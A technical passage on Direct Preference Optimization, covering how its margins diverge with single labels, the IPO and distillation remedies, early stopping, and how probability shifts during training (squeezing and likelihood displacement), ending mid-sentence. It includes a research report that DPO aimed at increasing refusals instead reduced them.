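When preferences are known exactly, DPO stops widening the margin for each pair at a finite value, because some judges disagree with the rest. A real dataset usually holds one judgment per pair, so the data contain no disagreement about that pair. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal model then gives the rejected response a probability of zero at every value of $\beta$.

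### A single label looks like certainty

The best margin derived above, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, also applies when $p$ is the share of labels in the dataset that favour one response. Raising $p$ from 50% to 91% increases this margin by 2.3, as does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. At 100%, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best reward gap between the two responses is infinite. The optimal policy depends on this gap divided by $\beta$, which is still infinite for any finite $\beta$, so it gives the rejected response zero probability even when $\beta$ is large.

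This might be acceptable if every judge really preferred the chosen response, but small samples can also be unanimous by chance. Suppose 80% of judges prefer $y$. A single label is always unanimous. Three labels all favour $y$ with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, and ten do so 11% of the time. The team would need 21 labels to bring this chance below 1%.

With one label per pair, a fifth of the labels will record the minority view. In a set of 3,000 such pairs, the optimum assigns zero probability to the response most judges prefer in about 600 pairs.

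In the ideal case, setting $\beta=1$ reproduced the judges' 80/20 split when the reference model gave both responses equally often. With only one label for the pair, the same setting gives a 100/0 split. This loss of variety comes from overfitting, unlike the low entropy at small $\beta$ in the ideal case, which came from the objective itself.

### Three actions and a handful of comparisons

Azar and colleagues checked the argument on bandit problems, in which a model chooses among a few fixed actions without a prompt. Their model had one adjustable number for each of three actions. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The results hardly varied between seeds.

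*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* compares DPO with IPO, a related method it introduces that uses a squared-error loss. In one dataset, $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $a$ beat $c$, once each. DPO ended up choosing $a$ every time, whatever the value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed close to the reference when $\beta$ was large. The paper sets aside the case where the three comparisons form a circle, with $c$ beating $a$. In that case, the DPO loss has a finite minimum at the reference itself, because any margin that improves one comparison must worsen another.

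They also report that DPO drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero at every $\beta$. The dataset printed for that experiment cannot have produced this result, because it contains only two opposite judgments on $a$ and $b$, so neither method's loss depends on the number for $c$. The claim still holds for a dataset in which $c$ loses, since the loss then keeps falling as $c$ becomes less likely. Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in practice, because most responses in a small dataset appear only once or twice and many of them never win.

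These runs show that an optimiser can drive the loss to its degenerate minimum when training is long and each response has its own parameter. A language model trained for one or two passes over its data meets neither condition.

### A loss with a finite target

The infinity comes from the log-odds, which have no upper limit. IPO replaces them with the preference probability itself. Let $p(y\succ\mu)$ be the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that supplied the compared responses. IPO starts from the objective

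$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y\succ\mu)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which has the same form as the RLHF objective, so its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$. Write $h$ for the log-ratio gap between two responses, $\rho_\theta(y)-\rho_\theta(y')$. At the optimum,

$$h = \frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}.$$

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so $h$ can never exceed $1/\beta$.

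To turn this equation into a loss, one squares the difference between its two sides. Nobody observes $p(y\succ\mu)$, but Azar and colleagues prove that an individual label, 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost, can take the place of the difference in probabilities. On average this changes the loss only by a constant. Each pair then counts twice, once in each order. With $h$ now standing for the gap of the chosen response over the rejected one, the two terms combine:

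$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2+h^2\right]=\left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\text{constant}.$$

The target gap is therefore $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta=0.1$. If the gap grows beyond 5, the loss rises and training reduces the gap.

IPO still treats a single label as certain, but the resulting error is limited. At $\beta=0.1$, its optimal gap is 5 with one label and would be 3 with many labels split 80/20. For DPO, the gaps are infinite and 13.9. A finite target doesn't guarantee variety. If the reference gives two responses equally often, one label leads IPO to give the chosen response 62% of the time at $\beta=1$, but 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandit problems, so evidence of its value for language models has to come from other experiments.

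### Optima that leave the training data behind

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to whole datasets. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for every response. Proposition 1 states that, for every positive $\beta$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, relative to the reference, are infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss.

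Their Corollary 1 shows that a model reaches one of these minima if and only if its total probability on rejected responses goes to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability. Nothing determines how much the chosen responses keep. With 100 possible responses and two training pairs, one model could give each chosen response half of the probability, while another could give each of them one part in a billion and put the rest on a response that no judge saw. Both models give the rejected responses no probability, so both have a loss of zero.

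Fisch and colleagues call this a form of overfitting in which the model almost never produces the good training responses, rather than repeating its training data. Models at the minimum can also have very different entropies. In the same example, a model could spread its probability evenly over the 98 responses that were never rejected, for an entropy of 4.58, just below the 4.61 of an even spread over all 100. It could also put almost all of its probability on one response.

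The existence of such minima does not show that training finds them. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, each step of plain gradient descent raises the parameter of a chosen response, lowers that of a rejected one and leaves all others unchanged. The chosen responses would therefore gain probability, and training would not move towards unseen responses.

The outcome can differ when responses share parameters. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which has one parameter per word and ignores word order. Suppose the chosen response is "the film is great" and the rejected one is "the film is awful". Training raises the parameter for "great" and lowers the one for "awful". "Great" becomes more likely at every position, so the model increasingly favours "great great great great", and the words "the film is" become improbable. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the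 probability of the chosen response falls at every step.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words that all start out equally likely, the probability of "the film is great" rises at first, then falls below its starting value once the log-ratio gap passes about 24. At $\beta=0.1$, that gap corresponds to a margin of 2.4, which ordinary training could easily reach. At $\beta=0.5$, it corresponds to a margin of 12, where the gradient is almost zero.

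### How much β slows the drift

Fisch and colleagues write that $\beta$ "does not help" because it can limit how fast the optimiser approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change where the optimiser ends up. As before, fitting a pair to 99% takes a margin of 4.6, which requires a log-ratio gap of $4.6/\beta$. The table compares this gap with the one that a true 80/20 preference would justify and with IPO's target.

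| β | Gap justified by an 80/20 preference | DPO gap at 99% | DPO gap at 99.9% | IPO target for one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 139 | 460 | 691 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 46 | 69 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.5 |

If training stops when the loss on each pair reaches 0.01, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one grow by a factor of about 100 at $\beta=1$, the $10^{20}$ given earlier at $\beta=0.1$, and $10^{200}$ at $\beta=0.01$. If the reference favoured neither response, the model at $\beta=1$ still writes the rejected one about 1% as often as the preferred one. At the two smaller values, it never does in practice. In every row, though, the gap at 99% is more than three times the justified gap.

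How long does the drift take? Suppose the gap on one pair responds to its gradient at a constant rate $c$, and no other pair interferes. Under plain gradient descent the margin then satisfies

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=c\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m+e^{m}-1=c\,\beta^2\,t.$$

Once the margin is large, it grows only as the logarithm of training time. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the margin, which adds 23 to the gap at $\beta=0.1$ and 2.3 at $\beta=1$.

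The factor $\beta^2$ also delays learning when $\beta$ is very small. At $ct=1000$, the gap is 6.9 for $\beta=1$ and 22 for $\beta=0.1$, but only 4.9 for $\beta=0.01$, where the margin is still close to zero. Adam weakens this effect because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. For the same reason, it can move a model further into the region where plain gradient descent would be very slow.

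So Fisch and colleagues are right about the minimum of the loss, but teams never train to it. For a run that stops at a given training loss, $\beta$ determines how far the model has moved from the reference model. Their experiments support this reading. They tried seven values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100, and the best one for DPO depended on the dataset.

### Stopping early

Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit this kind of overfitting, and Im and Li (2024) provide some theory for it in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*. Most theory of generalisation concerns models trained to almost zero loss or ignores training, but Im and Li follow the margins through a limited number of gradient steps. They assume one-token responses and train only the model's final layer. The prompts fall into $K$ concepts, such as personality traits. Each concept has one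 cluster of prompts that match it and another of prompts that don't, and every cluster has $Q$ training examples.

Under further conditions on the clusters, they prove that at a certain point in training every training margin probably lies between 0.027 and 1.10. All pairs are then in the right order, yet at $\beta=0.1$ no log-ratio gap exceeds 11. At that moment the share of new pairs in the wrong order is at most

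$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

This shows that DPO can rank new pairs correctly long before its margins diverge. The result can't be used to decide how many pairs to collect. Even for a single concept, the simplified bound falls below one half, the error rate of guessing, only with about six billion examples per cluster, though the appendix has a tighter bound. Im and Li also trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B to recognise statements that fit between one and sixteen personas. Margins on both training and new statements grew more slowly with more personas, as the theory predicts.

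Held-out loss may be a misleading guide to when to stop training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with DPO for many passes over their data. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of its starting checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2, a set of test instructions. This win rate rose during the first few passes and then dropped considerably for every base model. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one. A team that relies on early stopping would therefore do better to judge generated answers at several checkpoints than to watch the loss alone.

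### Pairs that constrain one another

Proposition 1 also assumes that each pair has its own parameters. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so training on one pair changes the probabilities for others. Suppose ten prompts are so alike that the model gives the same probabilities for all of them, and that eight labels favour a formal answer and two an informal one. This is equivalent to having ten labels on one pair, and the loss has a finite minimum at a margin of 1.39.

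In the simplified setting of Im and Li, the margin of pair $j$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_i \beta^2\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\big(\mathbf{y}_{w,j}-\mathbf{y}_{l,j}\big)^{\!\top}\big(\mathbf{y}_{w,i}-\mathbf{y}_{l,i}\big)\; g(x_i)^{\top}g(x_j).$$

Here each $\mathbf{y}$ is a vector with a 1 at the position of the response's token and zeros elsewhere, and $g(x)$ is the model's internal vector for a prompt. Pair $i$ affects pair $j$ only if they share a response token and their prompt vectors overlap. Two pairs with the same tokens reinforce each other if their labels match and oppose each other if the labels are reversed.

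Fisch and colleagues point out that language models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs, and that most pairs have only one or a few labels. A model that large can usually distinguish two similar prompts and fit conflicting labels on them. Sharing parameters may therefore only delay the divergence, and a few thousand pairs on scattered subjects would contain few contradictions to delay it.

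*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no setting of the parameters reproduces the true rewards, DPO settles on the closest fit, and the frequency of each comparison in the data determines which fit counts as closest. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference has $\theta=0$. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, so DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first more likely than the third. Raising $\theta$ also makes the second response, which has the highest reward, less likely.

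At $\beta=1$ the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. The data are unlimited and their labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so neither early stopping nor more labels of the same kind would help. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not reduce the average reward in this way, even with the same one-parameter model. More comparisons that include the second response would solve the problem.

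Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers are restricted so that they account for the part of the true reward that the model can't express. The researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. This result suggests that the problem may also matter in full-size models, although one-parameter models exaggerate it.

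### Why a separate reward model may help

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same logistic loss, so in principle its rewards should diverge too. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice they don't, because developers regularise the reward model and it ends up underfitting. The underfitted model assigns a finite reward gap to a pair whose labels all agree, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

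Fisch and colleagues tried to restore the reference term's effect through distillation. They trained an explicit reward model on the pairs, then trained the language model until the difference between its implicit rewards matched the difference between the reward model's scores. Because those scores are finite, the difference the language model has to match is also finite. One variant used five reward models and added a penalty for moving away from the reference.

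They tested this on summaries of online posts. A reward model trained on human judgments relabelled all the pairs and later scored the results, so that the "true" preference was known. They drew training sets of 30,000 relabelled pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Every method improved on the starting model with every training set. All the methods that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less. Distillation from a single reward model did best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

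On a dataset of helpful dialogue without a planted bias, the differences were small. The five-model variant beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%, while distillation from one reward model won and lost equally often.

These results support using an explicit reward model when the labels are skewed, but they are weak evidence that infinite margins were DPO's main problem. IPO also has a finite target, yet distillation outperformed both IPO and DPO. Fisch and colleagues also used a validation set to choose checkpoints and settings, which would have kept the worst overtraining out of the comparison.

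### How many pairs are enough

Judges' preferences may not fit any set of scores. If 80% prefer $a$ to $b$ and 80% prefer $b$ to $c$, the Bradley-Terry model requires 94% to prefer $a$ to $c$. If the true figure is also 80%, no scores fit all three preferences, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses ($a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, $c$ over $a$). The sum is zero if Bradley-Terry holds, and here it is 1.39. They prove that a mismatch leaves some excess loss however large the model and the dataset are, provided that no preference is too close to certain and the scores have a fixed limit.

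They also bound the excess loss after training on $n$ pairs. The bound is the sum of the mismatch, the error from the network's limited ability to express the best scores, a term for the variety of functions the network could fit, and a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If scores stay between −1 and 1, the last term alone is about 0.11 for 3,000 pairs at 95% confidence. This guarantees only that the accuracy of the implicit rewards is within 46 percentage points of the best possible, which is very weak. For 260,000 pairs, roughly the size of a large Olmo 3 dataset, the guarantee is within 15 points. The proof requires clipped scores and excludes certain preferences, so it does not cover ordinary DPO on pairs whose margins diverge.

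The number of pairs is also only part of what matters. Judges compare a small selection of responses, and the trained model may come to prefer others whose quality nobody checked. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study this through coverage, on the assumption that the reference model wrote the compared responses. They measure how well the data cover a model $\pi$ by

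$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where a smaller value means better coverage. In the earlier example of a model that always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in a hundred, the KL divergence was 4.6, and $C^\pi$ is 100. If the reference gives that answer one time in ten thousand, $C^\pi$ rises to 10,000 but the divergence only doubles, to 9.2. Among 6,000 responses sampled for the prompt, the answer would appear about 60 times in the first case and probably not at all in the second. The KL penalty hardly registers this difference, which is why Huang and colleagues consider it too weak.

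Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces each log ratio in the DPO loss with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. This corresponds to adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in step with $C^\pi$. If rewards span a range of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about 22,000. With the added penalty, the limit is on the order of 11. The logarithm would still allow a rejected response's probability to go to zero, but the method also clips the margin, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin is wide enough.

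With this method, the trained model's average reward falls short of any comparison model's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$, where $C^\pi$ is the coverage of that comparison model alone and $n$ is the number of pairs. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many pairs. For DPO, the guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered model that training could produce. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which every value of $\beta$ leaves DPO either over-optimised or far too cautious. Their bound for the new method still doesn't give a usable sample size, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If that range is 3, the factor multiplies the required number of pairs by about 160,000.

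Many teams train on responses written by other models, so the reference did not generate their data. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for this situation. It divides the pairs into separate subsets, trains a small add-on to the model on each with a DPO-like loss, and gives every response roughly the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to it. A response favoured by the model from one subset therefore gains little unless the others also favour it. Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the pairs cover the comparison model's responses, and the method does not need to know where the responses in the data came from. But the proof treats every possible response as a separate entry in a table, and the required number of pairs grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it impossibly large for free text.

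The experiments are more encouraging, since PEPO's win rate levelled off while DPO's fell. At each method's best checkpoint, PEPO beat the starting model 76% of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 71% for chi-squared preference optimisation. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87% and 83%. The data came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other models, so the conditions for the chi-squared guarantee did not hold. Two or three subsets were enough. On two of the models, using more made the results worse because each add-on had fewer pairs to learn from. Even with three subsets, a team with 3,000 pairs would have only 1,000 per subset.

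## Where the probability goes during training

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so training can make both responses in a pair less likely. Other responses then gain the lost probability, but Fisch and colleagues' proof does not determine which ones. That depends on how a language model turns scores into probabilities and on the weights that different responses share.

### Pushing down one token of three

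A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides the results by their sum to get probabilities. Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A gradient step of size 1 to lower one token's log-probability reduces its logit by one minus its probability. It also raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability.

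If C is the rejected token, its logit falls by 0.95, while A's rises by 0.70 and B's by 0.25. The new probabilities are about 0.81 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.01 for C, and entropy falls from 1.08 to 0.77 bits. B's probability falls by more than C's, although the step did not target B. If A is the rejected token, the same step gives probabilities of about 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06, and entropy rises to 1.23 bits.

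Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the term "squeezing effect" for the movement of probability to the output that is already most likely. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, pushing down the probability of one option always raises the probability of the most likely other option. The remaining options tend to fall, and they fall further when the distribution is peaked and the option pushed down was already improbable. In a simulation with 50 options, they pushed down one with a probability of about 0.00001, and the most likely option gained probability while even fairly likely options lost much of theirs.

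How likely must the rejected token be for a push to spread the distribution? For a small step of size $\varepsilon$ on token $y$, the change in entropy (in natural-log units) is

$$\Delta H \approx \varepsilon\big[\,p_y(\log p_y + H) - \mathrm{Cov}(p,\log p)\,\big],$$

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model. It is never negative, because $p$ and $\log p$ rise together, so entropy can rise only if $p_y$ exceeds $e^{-H}$. In the example this threshold is 0.47, and only A clears it. A push on B would lower entropy to 0.59 bits, even further than a push on C.

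If the rejected token is sampled at random from the model, the rises and falls in entropy from lowering its probability cancel on average for small steps. Judges don't reject at random, but on-policy responses at least consist largely of tokens that are likely under the model. Off-policy responses, written by people or other models, contain more improbable tokens, and lowering the probability of those tokens nearly always concentrates the model's distribution.

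A likely token also doesn't stay likely if training keeps pushing it down. The table repeats the step on A.

| Pushes on A | A | B | C | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.360 | 0.059 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.537 | 0.065 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.762 | 0.058 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.921 | 0.034 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.978 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

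After two pushes B has overtaken A, and every further push moves more probability to B. Overfitting can cause entropy loss in this way. On a pair with a single label the pushes weaken but never stop, so each further pass over the data pushes down a rejected response that is already improbable. (Real steps are far smaller than the ones in the table.)

### Adding the push on the chosen response

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the squeezing. When both responses are single tokens that follow the same text, one combined step raises the chosen logit by 1, lowers the rejected logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. With B chosen and C rejected, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and entropy stays almost the same, at 1.09 bits. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the chosen token can never lose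 probability in this setting if the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. They conclude that squeezing does not fully explain why chosen responses become less likely under DPO.

Ren and Sutherland agree that the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel when the preceding text is identical. But in longer responses, the preceding text is identical only up to the first word that differs. After that word, the downward push on each rejected token changes a prediction based on text that isn't in the chosen response. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, this also affects its predictions elsewhere.

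One formula covers these cases. Write $g(z)$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ with respect to the model's weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the log-probability of any response $z$ by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\; g(z)^{\top}\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big].$$

Setting $z=y_w$ shows that the chosen response gains probability only if $\|g(y_w)\|^2$ exceeds $g(y_w)^{\top}g(y_l)$. It loses probability if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient has a sufficiently larger norm. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive this condition in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. When they trained the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

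The formula also explains why training affects responses outside the pair. The 2025 paper *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reported that after a single step on a single pair, responses close in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability, while the probability of unrelated responses barely changed.

Jian and colleagues state as a theorem that when the chosen response loses probability, most of it flows to the model's most likely response. The formula doesn't support this in general, because a response's gain depends on its gradient as well as its probability. In their test, they asked the model for 11 × 12, used five correct answers as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected, and left the most likely response out of both groups. That response gained probability during DPO, but so did the chosen answers, and the test covered only one prompt.

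### Curves from 5,000 pairs

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models with about as much data as the team might have. They drew 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public set of dialogues, and another 5,000 from UltraFeedback. They used four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and of many other kinds of response, including rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, unrelated sentences and shuffled words.

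Under DPO, every kind of response in the comparison ended up less likely. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell, but more slowly than that of the rejected ones. Rephrasings of the chosen responses also lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, so the models had learned something that carried over to wording outside the training data.

To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in each chosen response. Over eight passes through the data, this sum rose from −113 to −63. In a response of 100 tokens, that would raise the typical probability of the top token from 32% to 53%. The top tokens need not form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this sharpening could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

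The mechanism predicts a stronger effect after longer supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, because this fine-tuning makes the model more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned for zero, one or ten passes before DPO, and found that log-probabilities fell faster after more passes once DPO began. This is relevant in practice because teams usually fine-tune on the chosen responses first.

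Their remedy was to include the rejected responses in the fine-tuning stage, so that these responses would already be likely when DPO began pushing them down. They tested it on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku as judges. Before DPO, the model fine-tuned on both kinds of response won only 47% of comparisons with the model fine-tuned in the usual way. After four passes of DPO it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude, and after six passes 67% and 54%. These figures exclude degenerate replies, the failure that squeezing should cause most directly. Both models produced such replies, though the remedy made them less common.

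Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tried the same remedy on Pythia-410M in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, also with 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. The chosen responses' log-probability fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO. The remedy may therefore improve a model's replies without keeping the chosen responses likely.

### Pairs that resemble each other

The chosen response's probability can fall while the loss improves, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

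Displacement can happen even with a small dataset and short responses. Razin and colleagues trained three models, each on one prompt at a time, to answer whether they would make a given statement. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3% at its lowest point. Nearly all of that probability went to other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case, so a user would hardly have noticed. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%. "Yes" gained 40 percentage points on average in the first five steps, which reversed the answer. The reversal was temporary, because by step 25 most of the gain belonged to variants of "no".

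Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of this vector with the model's internal vector for the text so far. Training moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "No" is $(1,0)$, "Never" is $(1,1)$ and "Yes" is $(-1,-1)$. The internal vector then moves in the direction $(0,-1)$, and a unit move leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. As a result, "No" loses probability unless "Yes" starts out much less likely than "Never". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which favours the chosen token, so displacement occurs only when the movement of the internal vector outweighs that adjustment.

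For longer responses, the similarity of the internal vectors matters too. Let $\mathbf{h}_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions of the chosen response, and $\mathbf{h}_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \mathbf{h}_w^{\top}\mathbf{h}_l - \|\mathbf{h}_w\|^2.$$

This resembles the gradient condition above, with internal vectors in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts more displacement. To test this prediction, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each set separately. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of the chosen responses fell. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. Neither the number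 of edits separating the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their final internal vectors predicted how much the probability fell.

The score partly reflects response length. Internal vectors for different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected response raises the score by adding terms. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. A team can compute the score before training, with one pass of the model over its data.

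Displacement extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen responses also fell on a test set.

### Refusals lost to DPO

In the most serious case in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make two already moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They used only about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and the researchers labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one.

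One pass of DPO reduced refusals on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. This happened even though the data was on-policy, meaning the models had written both responses in each pair themselves. Refusals did not drop when the pairs were made from other models' responses and each contained one clear refusal and one clear non-refusal. In this experiment, the contrast between the two responses mattered more than which model wrote them.

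Razin and colleagues found that filtering the training pairs worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which left roughly 18 pairs.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59 | −48 | fell sharply |
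| DPO with a likelihood term | +20 | +29 | no drop |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −46 | −28 | rose the most |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. At the reported batch size of 32, one pass over 18 pairs takes a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Some of the protection could therefore come from making fewer updates, although that would not explain why refusals rose above their starting level.

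Replacing DPO with IPO did not stop chosen responses from losing probability in experiments by Razin and colleagues. With IPO's coefficient set to 0.01, the target log-ratio gap was 50, and chosen log-probabilities fell by 66 to 73. Although finite, that target is large enough to allow substantial displacement.

Displacement may not always be harmful. Developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where many wordings are acceptable. But in mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does damage.

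### Weaker pushes on improbable responses

If pushing down already improbable responses causes the harm, a natural remedy is to stop doing so. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are easy to tell from good ones. The loss on a pair with an easy negative is small, but DPO's weight often doesn't reduce the gradient enough.

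Mouiche and Bahi add a gate that multiplies the log ratio of the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-g\,\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. The gate $g$ is 0.99 at $s=0.20$, where training proceeds almost as usual, and falls to 0.02 at $s=0.02$. The gradient computation treats $g$ as a constant, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the gate.

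In the earlier example, with log ratios of +2 and −10 and $\beta=0.1$, the margin was 1.2 and the weight 0.23. A gate of 0.02 shrinks the margin to 0.22 and raises the weight to 0.45. The push on the rejected response almost disappears, and the push on the chosen one nearly doubles. The gate therefore also keeps the chosen response's probability rising for longer.

The table shows changes in log-probability since supervised fine-tuning for Pythia-410M on 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. Cal-DPO is a DPO variant that trains implicit rewards towards a fixed target.

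| Method | Chosen | Log-ratio gap | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | 8.9 | −20.3 |
| IPO | −1.0 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | 8.5 | −1.4 |

Ordinary DPO produced the widest gap of these methods and did the most damage to everything else. With the gate, the log-probability of the rejected response still fell by about 7.3, making it roughly 1,500 times less likely, so the model was still learning the preference. IPO and Cal-DPO gave much of the same protection without a gate, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting the gap.

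A second version of the gate uses a low percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean. With its default settings, this gate never falls below 0.44, yet it raised the chosen responses slightly more, by 1.3. So raising the chosen responses doesn't require removing nearly all of the downward push, at least on this model.

A drawback of the gate is that its threshold may need adjusting for each model. When Mouiche and Bahi combined the gate with fine-tuning on both responses and used one untuned threshold for four models, the combination reduced the collapse of rejected responses on three. On Pythia-410M the gate barely activated, and chosen responses still fell by 5.4.

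Jian and colleagues instead constrain the gradients. Their method treats supervised fine-tuning and DPO as two levels of one optimisation problem, with fine-tuning below and DPO above, so that preference training always builds on a good starting model. It also adds the penalty

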